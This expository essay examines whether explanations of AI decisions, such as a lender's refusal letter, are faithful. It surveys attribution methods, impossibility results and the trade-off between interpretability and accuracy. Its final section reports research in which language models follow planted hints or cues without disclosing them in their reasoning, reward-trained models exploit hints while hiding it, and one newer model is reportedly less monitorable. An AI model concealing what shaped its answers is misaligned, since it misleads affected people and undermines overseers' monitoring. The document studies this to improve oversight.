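This goes too far. "Unstable employment" gets the worst possible result on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, because the lender's scorecard doesn't use employment. Measures that differ on which true reasons are best can still all give an invented reason a bad score, and that matters a lot to an applicant. An explanation of one decision also doesn't have to reproduce the whole model. "With a sufficient income, you would have got the loan" is short and exactly true. Verifying predictions is a good way to check whether a model works overall, but the applicant wouldn't learn from it that the lender had the wrong income on file.

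However, the sceptics are right to object to bare claims of faithfulness. A lender that reports "95 percent faithful explanations" tells readers very little unless it also names the measure, the changes it tested and the reference applicant. Context can justify those choices only if they are made before anyone sees which explanations pass.

### When methods disagree in practice

Many people who build models know that explanations of the same output can conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. 22 almost always used several methods on the same output, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most didn't mind if only the numbers differed, since different methods use different scales. They worried when the methods named different top features, ranked them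 differently or disagreed about the direction of a feature's effect. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One dataset described criminal defendants by seven features. For a neural network trained on it, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods ranked the features in partly reversed order for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 features, and stronger still on news text, where each word is a feature. But LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on which regions of an image mattered.

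In an online study, about two dozen researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Two conflicting explanations can both be correct, as with SHAP's 55 points for low income and LIME's 64, so the conflict alone doesn't show that either is unfaithful. But a person who sees only one of them may mistake it for the whole answer.

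*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more. This could help if the training also makes the model simpler, since Krishna and colleagues found signs that disagreement grows with complexity. But two methods can agree and both be misleading, and developers who stop looking for conflicts lose a useful warning that an explanation may be wrong.

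### What attributions cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a deeper limit on all attribution methods that are complete and linear, including the popular methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete, or additive, if the contributions sum to the difference between the model's output and the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the contribution it would have had on its own.

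Suppose, for example, that a lender's model scores people by income alone. An applicant earning £30,000 scores 640, and the baseline is someone earning £50,000, who scores 700. A complete method must attribute the whole 60-point gap to income, because income is the only feature. But the score might rise steadily between the two incomes, or it might fall to 630 at £35,000 before climbing to 700. The explanation is the same either way, though a £5,000 raise would increase the applicant's score in the first case and lower it in the second.

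Bilodeau and colleagues can construct models whose output near a given case depends on a single feature in any way they like, then change the models' behavior further from that case to give the attribution any value they choose. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore can't tell these models apart. Because the attribution method is linear, the same argument extends to many features.

They put this in the terms of a statistical test. Suppose an applicant uses some rule to decide, from the attribution alone, whether a raise would lower her score. The rule's sensitivity is its guaranteed chance of detecting that a raise would hurt, whichever such model the lender uses. Its specificity is its guaranteed chance of not giving a false alarm when a raise would help. The theorem states that

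specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing can do just as well as a rule for detecting harm, because any rule that is sure to detect it at least 80 percent of the time will also raise a false alarm at least 80 percent of the time on at least one model.

The theorem applies only when the feature varies over a range, the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, and the model is flexible enough to respond nonlinearly to the feature. Neural networks usually meet these conditions. The theorem does not cover the lender's three yes-or-no marks, but the two scorecards that shared contributions of 55, 45 and 20 illustrate a similar problem.

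Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attributions also fail on real models, outside these worst cases. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval, and checked whether one could tell from the attributions if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because both questions concern small changes, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

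The remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then test the model directly. Someone who wants to know whether a £5,000 raise would help can run the model with £5,000 more income. Broader questions need many more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a ten-feature model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a given kind of sensitivity more than 90 percent of the time, without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

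In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised 30 November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues extend the question beyond attributions. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other cases more than the output alone does. This is a stronger requirement than faithfulness, because a true explanation can leave the model's behaviour on other cases entirely open. They prove that SHAP and anchors are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, however large, and that counterfactual explanations are uninformative if it could be any smooth function. The same methods become informative once the recipient knows that the tree is shallow or that the function can't change too quickly.

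An explanation of a single decision can be far more useful when it comes with a fact about how the model behaves in general. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that with an income of £45,000 she would have scored 660. If that is all she knows, then for all she can tell the model might still refuse her at £46,000. But if the lender also guarantees that a £1,000 change in income never changes the score by more than two points, she can work out that any income from £40,000 to £50,000 would get her at least 650.

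### When inputs carry the same information

Correlated features cause a separate difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that uses both income and debt-to-income ratio. Because the two are closely related, a model can predict about equally well by relying mostly on either. If the lender retrains the model from a different random starting point, the feature that SHAP ranks as most important may change from income to the debt-to-income ratio.

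Caraker and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature without ties. If two equally accurate models rely on two such features in opposite orders, a faithful ranking has to change with the model, so it can't be stable. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68 percent. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that Shapley values have a related flaw, in that an input and its copy do not always receive interchangeable values.

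Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models, averaging their attributions and reporting a tie where the features are interchangeable. This reduces reversals to under 1 percent. It is a sensible way to learn what matters in the data, but a refusal letter has to explain the decision of the particular model that refused the applicant. If that model relied on income, then income is the true reason, even if a retrained model would have relied on something else. Averaged Shapley values would be true of her refusal only if the lender had also scored her with the average of those models.

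### When the provider checks its own explanation

The difficulties described so far arise even if everyone is honest. Others arise because lenders and refused applicants often want different things from an explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with cooperative settings, such as a company debugging its own model, where everyone wants the most revealing explanation. A lender has no incentive to reveal that much if it expects the applicant to use the explanation against it. A provider with an interest in the outcome can choose or shape an explanation that hides the real grounds for its decision.

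Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations can't achieve the law's aims in such disputes. Several explanations of one decision can be defensible, so the provider has discretion over which to give, and outsiders can hardly supervise that choice. They add that an examiner with enough access to test the explanations properly would usually do better to test the decisions directly. If society is unwilling to give providers this discretion, the only solution they see is to forbid opaque models in those uses and require interpretable or similarly constrained ones.

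The conclusion is strongest for attributions, because no event in the applicant's life could prove that her income really lowered her score by 55 points. A counterfactual is easier to disprove. If the lender tells her that a sufficient income would have got her the loan, she can test the statement once she has a job that pays enough. If she then reapplies with nothing else changed and the same model refuses her again, the statement was false.

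Applicants could also compare letters. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied an auditor or group of users who collect decisions and explanations and check whether they are consistent with one another. They found that this can take a prohibitively large number of queries, especially when the model has many features. Eight letters would be enough to check the lender's scorecard completely, but only because it has just eight kinds of applicant.

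An auditor who can run the model is in a much better position, because checking the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of the applicant's letter takes only three runs: one with her real data, one without the stated reasons and one with only those reasons. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommends giving independent auditors secure, privileged access to private information, partly because organisations that report on themselves may have poor incentives to be accurate. Giving auditors access can still fail if the lender bought its model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that outside suppliers may be reluctant to reveal how their models work, which makes independent validation difficult.

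They also list, as a limit of current methods, the lack of a universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. A rule that only requires "accurate" explanations therefore lets the provider write the explanation, choose the measure and judge the result. A regulator could take the last two tasks away from the provider by specifying, for each type of decision, what a stated reason claims, which reference applicant to use and how large an error is acceptable. The lender would also have to keep the version of the model that refused each applicant, because nobody could check the reasons in an old refusal letter against a retrained model.

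## Whether understandable models are less accurate

The cost of forbidding opaque models in important decisions depends on how well interpretable models predict. Many people believe that a model has to lose accuracy to become understandable. Stated exactly, the belief is that for a given task this gap is large:

gap = accuracy of the best opaque model − accuracy of the best interpretable model

A fair comparison is between the best model of each kind. If a finely tuned neural network beats a careless scorecard, the reason may only be that the scorecard was badly built. A big enough network could imitate any scorecard, so in theory the best network is at least as accurate as the best scorecard. In practice it can be less accurate, because a flexible model trained on limited data may learn chance patterns in those data.

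A lender still choosing a model could use the three-mark scorecard, which is easy to explain but may misjudge more applicants than a neural network would. This problem differs from the conflict between faithful and simple explanations, which arises once the lender has chosen a model.

### The arguments

People who argue that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability usually cite the statistician Leo Breiman. *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Breiman reasoned that the processes behind real data are complicated and mostly unknown, so a model simple enough to read will usually miss part of them and predict less well. He also thought that a model that predicts badly is a poor source of information, however easy it is to read.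 He concluded that people should look for accuracy first and then learn what they can from the accurate model. DARPA later popularized the trade-off with a chart that plotted no measurements but placed types of model along a downward-sloping line, with neural networks at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued for using interpretable models instead of opaque ones in areas such as criminal justice and healthcare. She argued that many decisions in these areas use structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as income or previous arrests, and that on such data a careful analyst can usually make an interpretable model nearly as accurate as the best opaque one. She also argued that post-hoc explanations can misdescribe a model, so they don't make up for its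 opacity. She concluded that an opaque model offers little gain for a considerable risk where mistakes do serious harm. Rudin also thinks interpretability can improve accuracy, because people who can read a model notice errors in the data and correct them.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that proven accuracy can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium stabilizes mood. Medical theories about mechanisms have often been wrong, so a plausible mechanism is weaker evidence for a treatment than a good trial. London thinks that rejecting a model for its opacity will harm patients if tests show that it diagnoses them better. Afroogh and colleagues similarly distinguish trust, which may depend on understanding a system, from reliance, which requires only consistent performance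 that people can verify.

London's comparison has a weak point. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas an accuracy figure usually measures how well a model predicts old records. A model can predict old records very well and still be dangerous to use.

### Pneumonia, reoffending and public policy

In the 1990s, researchers compared models for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A neural network scored 0.86, and logistic regression, a simple linear method, scored 0.77.

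A neural network and a rule-based model were trained on the same records of pneumonia patients. The rule-based model learned that asthma *lowers* a patient's risk of dying. This pattern was real, because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Nobody could tell whether the neural network had learned the same thing, so the researchers decided against using it on patients. Testing its accuracy on more of those records would not have exposed the problem, since the asthmatic patients in them had received the same intensive care.

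Caruana and colleagues returned to pneumonia in 2015 with an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. Theirs also had terms for pairs of features, which work like the joint penalty on the lender's scorecard. The model's AUC was about 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a random forest, and doctors could see the asthma term and remove it. *A hybrid machine learning framework for analyzing human decision making* (2019) reports that results like these led the additive model's developers to call for interpretable models in mission-critical applications.

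A proper trial, in which hospitals used the network to decide whom to send home, would probably have caught the error, as London could reply, but only after some asthmatic patients had been harmed. Reading a curve can reveal the error without that harm.

In the best-known study of reoffending, Dressel and Farid (2018) made predictions from only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. They were right about 67 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent for COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use and whose formula is secret. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) measured accuracy and explainability in two real public policy settings and found no direct trade-off, partly because their participants did not find the supposedly interpretable models easier to follow.

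### Equally accurate models

Two facts about a defendant can match a commercial product because very different models often predict about equally well. Breiman himself named this the "Rashomon effect", as *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) recounts, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Can we Agree?* (2023) gives the formal definition of a set of equally accurate models, or Rashomon set:

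R = { f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε }

F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f, f\* is the model in F with the lowest error, and ε is the extra error one will tolerate. The set contains every model in F whose error is within ε of the error of f\*.

Suppose the lender has a rival scoring rule with smaller deductions and no joint penalty:

score = 700 − 20L − 20C − 10H

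The refused applicant scores 650 under this rule, and the lender approves her. Nobody can score less than 650, so the rival approves all eight kinds of applicant. It can still be as accurate as the original. Suppose the lender tests both rules on 1,000 people to whom it lent before it used any scorecard. The rules agree about 900 of them. The other 100 are of the three kinds that the original refuses, and 50 of those 100 repaid. The original would have wrongly refused the 50 who repaid, and the rival would have wrongly approved the 50 who did not, so the two rules make the same number of mistakes.

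The lender may still prefer the original, since a default usually costs it more than a lost customer. But that preference is based on the cost of mistakes, so the lender can't tell the applicant that accuracy required refusing her. Freiesleben and colleagues think such disagreement can give people grounds to contest a decision.

Both rules are also interpretable, so requiring an interpretable model wouldn't settle which one to use. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that different methods of fitting additive models can produce contradictory models with equal accuracy. Models that used only a few features could miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly, which their overall accuracy wouldn't reveal.

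### Why a large set probably contains a simple model

Suppose the most accurate deduction for low income is 33.7 points, but the lender wants multiples of ten, which people can add in their heads. If accuracy hardly changes within 5 points of 33.7, the lender can use 30. If accuracy suffers beyond 1 point, no multiple of ten is close enough. If accuracy hardly changes within 25 points, the lender can choose 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50.

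*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) makes the same argument about whole models. It assumes that every complex model has a simple model within some distance δ of it. Any ball of radius δ inside the set of equally accurate models then contains a simple model. Balls that don't overlap contain different simple models, so a larger set, which has room for more of these balls, contains more simple models.

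The argument depends mostly on the assumption. If no simple model comes close to the accuracy of a complex one on a task, the argument gives no reason to expect a simple model in the set.

Noise helps explain why the sets are often large. People fail to repay loans because they lose a job or have an accident after applying. No model can predict these events from the application form, so many models end up about equally good. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) concludes that Breiman's two best-known observations about models, a large Rashomon effect and a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, generally don't occur together in the same data.

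Computing the whole set is usually impractical, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests a rule of thumb. If several very different methods perform about equally well on the data, the set is probably large and worth searching for a simple model.

### Current measurements

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of comparison on a large scale in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 datasets, kept the 51 they considered realistic and suitable, and tested 16 kinds of model. One was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a modern additive model with terms for pairs of features. The main opaque alternatives were boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones, and tabular foundation models. A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on a vast number of tables, often artificial ones. Given a new table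 with some known outcomes, it predicts the rest without further training.

The table compares these models on five of the datasets.

| Dataset and measure | Linear model | EBM | Best boosted trees | Best foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit (AUC) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Credit card default (AUC) | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| German loans (AUC) | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.792 |
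| Polish company bankruptcy (AUC) | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.981 |
| Protein structure (error, low is good) | 5.14 | 4.23 | 3.38 | 2.91 |

On the three consumer credit datasets, the EBM is within 0.01 of the best opaque model, a difference no larger than the typical variation between test splits. The home equity data come from a competition whose organisers, according to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, thought no model could be both interpretable and accurate.

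The bankruptcy row supports Rudin less. The EBM beats the boosted trees, but a foundation model beats the EBM by 0.017. This means that out of every 1,000 pairs of one bankrupt and one surviving company, the foundation model ranks 19 the wrong way round and the EBM 36. On the protein data, the EBM's error is 45 percent larger than the best foundation model's. A likely reason is that additive models lose accuracy when many features act together, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes.

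The gap also depends heavily on which interpretable model researchers test. On one of seven datasets in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.358 on a measure where 1 is perfect. A decision tree scored 0.932, and XGBoost, a form of boosted trees, scored 0.974. Someone who tested only logistic regression would report a gap of 0.616, but the gap between XGBoost and the best interpretable model was at most 0.042.

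This may explain why earlier studies disagreed so much. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that compared the two kinds of model on 430 datasets. Neither kind was consistently better. Neural networks tended to perform better on larger datasets and those with more features, but their advantage shrank over time. For AUC, dataset size and similar factors left some of the variation in results unexplained, and 97 percent of that remainder was between papers rather than between datasets in the same paper. The result therefore depended a great deal on who made the comparison. A separate benchmark on 20 datasets, summarised in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), also found additive models competitive with opaque ones.

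Opaque models have improved since then. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reported the TabArena leaderboard from the end of October 2026, which had 99 entries. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, so a method rises by beating others on more datasets. Linear models scored 988, the best version of the EBM 1,254, LightGBM (another form of boosted trees) 1,411, and the foundation model TabAbax, in eleventh place, 1,676. TabAbax's lead over the EBM implies that it would win on about 92 percent of datasets.

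Elo counts wins but not their size, so it can make a small but consistent advantage look very large. The leaderboard also shows that, on average, the best method for each dataset had an error 21 percent lower than the EBM's, 17 percent lower than LightGBM's and 11 percent lower than TabAbax's. The EBM falls further behind when the task is to predict a quantity, such as a price, rather than a category. On those tasks it had 1,150 Elo points, while TabAbax had 2,024.

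Rudin's premise that the accuracy gap is usually small is therefore harder to defend for structured data in general than it was in 2018. It still looks sound for consumer credit, although the figures in the table predate the strongest foundation models.

Newer opaque models don't always outperform older ones. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the foundation model TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 datasets, compared with 0.828 for the older XGBoost. But in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the later TabPFN-3 scored 0.792 on MIMIC, a set of intensive-care records, while XGBoost scored 0.819.

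Some researchers are trying to make foundation models easier to inspect. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last layer of such a model so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes. On 55 datasets, the modified model performed as well as existing foundation models. A lender could use it to tell an applicant which past borrowers counted most in her assessment. But the network would still determine each borrower's weight, and *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports that there is very limited understanding of how such networks compute their predictions.

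### Models with hundreds of visible terms

The strongest results for interpretable models come from EBMs, which are much bigger than the lender's scorecard. With 20 features, as in the German loan data, an additive model can have 210 terms, 20 for single features and 190 for pairs. EBMs normally keep only the most useful pairs, but Erickson and colleagues got their best results by combining many separately tuned EBMs, and it is unclear whether people can understand such a model.

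An EBM is easier to check than a neural network because a reviewer can examine one term at a time, as doctors did with the asthma term. An applicant's score is exactly the sum of her terms, so a lender that uses a single EBM can report the largest ones without a post-hoc method that might misdescribe them.

But people can inspect every part of a model without grasping how it behaves. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a theory that people can understand only about seven rules at once. To find out what would happen if she paid off her cards, an applicant would have to find every term that involves card use and look up her new position in each. A computer could work out the answer for her, but it could also do that with a neural network.

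Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that even a single pairwise term in a model such as the EBM is often too irregular for anyone to interpret meaningfully or check against expert knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts each pairwise term to a simple bump. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models without pairwise terms and nearly as accurate as those with them.

The gap for EBMs therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using a model that an applicant could follow. The linear model gives a rough idea of that loss. It trails the best opaque model by 0.015 on home equity credit, 0.016 on German loans and 0.043 on credit card default. A good scorecard might do better, since it can give separate points for each band of income instead of assuming that every extra pound counts equally. These losses are modest, but a lender with millions of customers would notice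 them.

### The price of a one-sentence rule

Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, measured the cost of using a rule short enough to say aloud. The data came from an experiment in which a retailer mailed a $10 discount to a random subset of 176,961 households. Zhang looked for the most profitable rule that could state the whole policy in one sentence. The best three-clause rule selected both people who had spent a lot at Christmas but not in spring and people who had spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion.

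This rule earned 23 cents less per customer than the best opaque policy, a loss of 7.5 percent of profit. Compared with mailing the discount to everyone, the rule earned 38 cents more per customer and the opaque policy earned 61 cents more, so the rule kept about 62 percent of the gain from targeting. Whether the loss is small depends on whether it is compared with total profit or with that gain.

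Zhang also proved that a company does better to build the short rule directly from the data than to train an opaque model and then simplify it. Simplifying produces the short rule that most resembles the opaque model, and that rule may be less profitable than the best one the company could have built directly. This is a warning for lenders that plan to derive a readable scorecard from a neural network.

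For a company with 10 million customers, 23 cents each comes to $2.3 million a month. Zhang compares this with a $20 million fine that regulators impose 10 percent of the time, for an expected cost of $2 million, and notes that the company might choose not to comply. But the comparison only applies if the law requires the policy itself to be comprehensible. The GDPR doesn't require the model to be simple enough to state in a sentence, and it probably doesn't cover a $10 discount at all.

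### Language and images

Understandable models are much less accurate than opaque ones at tasks involving language and images. The inputs are pixels or fragments of words, which mean little on their own. If a bird moves slightly to the left in a photograph, almost every pixel may change although the bird is the same, so a scorecard that gave points for individual pixels would be useless. No one has built a model that writes a competent letter in steps people can follow. If opaque models were banned from such tasks, people would have to do the tasks themselves or give them up.

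*Interpretable Machine Learning* describes neural networks that classify an image by comparing it with stored examples and are as accurate as ordinary networks. They are only partly understandable, because people can see which examples the network used but can't follow the layers that calculate how similar the image is to each one.

A lender can also use the opaque model only for the tasks that need it. For example, the lender could have a language model read payslips and enter each applicant's income, then apply the scorecard. The applicant can check the income figure without knowing how the language model read it.

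### Accepting opacity in return for safeguards

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose an exception to explainability standards, but only for models that fall slightly short of them and perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. They argue that a bank that predicts its losses better is safer and may serve its customers better, so banning these models could lose both benefits.

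They are more cautious about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Supervisors might allow opaque models only for certain kinds of loan, or set a stricter minimum for the capital required when a bank uses one. Such a minimum is a sensible safeguard because it limits the damage from a model's mistake even if nobody finds it.

On the consumer credit data in the table, few opaque models would qualify, because an advantage of 0.002 is neither unambiguous nor significant. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that developers should demonstrate the improvement over simpler models in a variety of scenarios, but a developer who wants to use a neural network has little reason to build a strong simpler model for comparison. They also acknowledge the contrary view of Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute that complex models may not always predict better.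 Rudin has proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one exists, and that organisations should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This would work better if someone independent built the interpretable model.

Some of the safeguards are also weaker than they appear. Frequent testing can show that a model gives stable answers, but stable answers can still be wrong, as when a model always rates asthmatic patients as low-risk. The exception covers only models that fall slightly short on explainability, so it may exclude the most accurate models.

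The benefits and drawbacks of a more accurate but less understandable model also fall on different people. Better predictions help the bank and the borrowers it would otherwise have misjudged, while a refused applicant gets a poorer explanation. Under the GDPR, a model's complexity doesn't excuse the lender from explaining its decision to her, so a lender could have its supervisor's approval for a model and still be unable to give her the explanation it owes her.

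## When a language model explains itself

Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer and get a reply in good prose, which a random forest can't provide. A lender could have a language model read each application, decide on it, write any refusal letter and answer the applicant's questions.

A language model generates an explanation the same way it generated the decision, one fragment of text at a time, with each fragment depending on all the text before it. SHAP and LIME at least run a model on altered inputs and record how its output changes. When a language model explains its own refusal, no step compares the explanation with the computation behind the refusal. The reasons may still be correct, but the applicant can't tell that from the letter. *Noosemia* (De Santis and Rizzi, 2025) argues that fluent language leads people to attribute intentions and an inner life to these systems,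 so she may well read the letter as a sincere report.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train some of them, known as reasoning models, to do this at length. Such reasoning deserves more weight than an explanation requested afterward, because the model uses it as input when it writes the answer. But the answer may also depend on things the reasoning leaves out.

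### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't compare a model's stated reasons with the true ones, because nobody knows the true ones. The hint test gets around this by adding a cause on purpose. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it in four steps:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example by saying that a Stanford professor favours it.
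3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the written reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of these changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

As Young recounts, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such cues could shift models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more but mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. Models without reasoning training seem to mention cues even less often than reasoning models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that seven of them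 rarely mentioned the cue.

Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, and collected 10,276 changed answers. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

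The choice of judge mattered too. Young used two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and a keyword search backed by a panel of three language models for unclear cases.

| What the hint appealed to | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
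| The automated grader's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Like other faithfulness scores, these rates are hard to interpret without the details of the test.

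In Claude's column, the rates are highest for hints that suggest cheating. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent. If this pattern extends to credit decisions, a model might mention a forged payslip in its reasoning but omit an ordinary-looking postcode that changed the outcome.

An applicant would also normally see only the letter, not the reasoning behind it. Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, using a rougher, keyword-only count. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B were 93 percent and zero. Young suspects that models systematically suppress the information. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one option, so they had little reason to discuss anything else. Either way,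 a lender that keeps only the letters would lose most of the evidence.

### Results for newer models

A model that assesses loan applications would get much of its information from documents. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. The models had to give their views on questions such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and they received a cue about which side the user would prefer. The cue appeared in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool. It was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

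About half of the answers followed the cue. Gema and colleagues then checked whether the reasoning contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the cue. For all 15 models, such decisions appeared less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The first difference was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

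They also calculated how often a model followed a cue without saying so:

silent following = F × (1 − V)

F is the share of answers that follow the cue, and V is the share of those answers that disclose this in their reasoning. If half of the answers follow the cue and 60 percent of those disclose it, one answer in five follows the cue without disclosing it. A model can lower this last share by disclosing more or by following fewer cues.

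Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven of the 15, but sometimes only because they more often followed cues in the user's message without saying so. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help. A lender therefore can't rely on an instruction such as "state everything that influenced you". Disclosure was worst in conditions similar to those of a model reading bank statements through a tool, although the experiment was about opinions, not credit.

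Models may disclose more of their reasoning when they need to write it out to reach an answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares simple and complex hints on eleven models. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it, but if using the hint takes several steps, the model may have to write them down, where a reader can see them. All eleven models followed some simple hints without mentioning them, though the extent varied about tenfold between models. "Low income" on a form is also a simple cue, so a model may be able to use it in a credit decision without disclosing it.

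Newer models can be harder to monitor than earlier ones. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

### Incomplete or false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A language model spreads its computation over a vast number of operations, and any readable account has to omit most of them. They replaced all the text of reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20 percent of the answers, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

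Zaman and Srivastava also asked small models the same hinted question many times. With the professor hint, Google's Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. More attempts made little difference when the hints were in the metadata.

This is a generous measure. Suppose a model follows a hint in 128 answers and mentions it in only 16 of them. The chance that 16 answers drawn at random include at least one mention is

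1 − C(112, 16) / C(128, 16) ≈ 0.90

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The model scores 90 percent, but a person who gets one answer has only a one in eight chance of seeing the hint mentioned. A refused applicant gets one letter. If it omits the factor that decided her case, it fails to give her the principal reason, whether researchers call it unfaithful or incomplete.

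Failing a hint test doesn't make the rest of a model's reasoning false, and even when a model passes, its reasoning may omit causes other than the planted hint. Results may also not carry over to ordinary questions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method for improving explanations that gained 35 percentage points in hint tests but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

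### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers can also check a model's account by examining its computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the network from 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features influenced which others in producing an answer.

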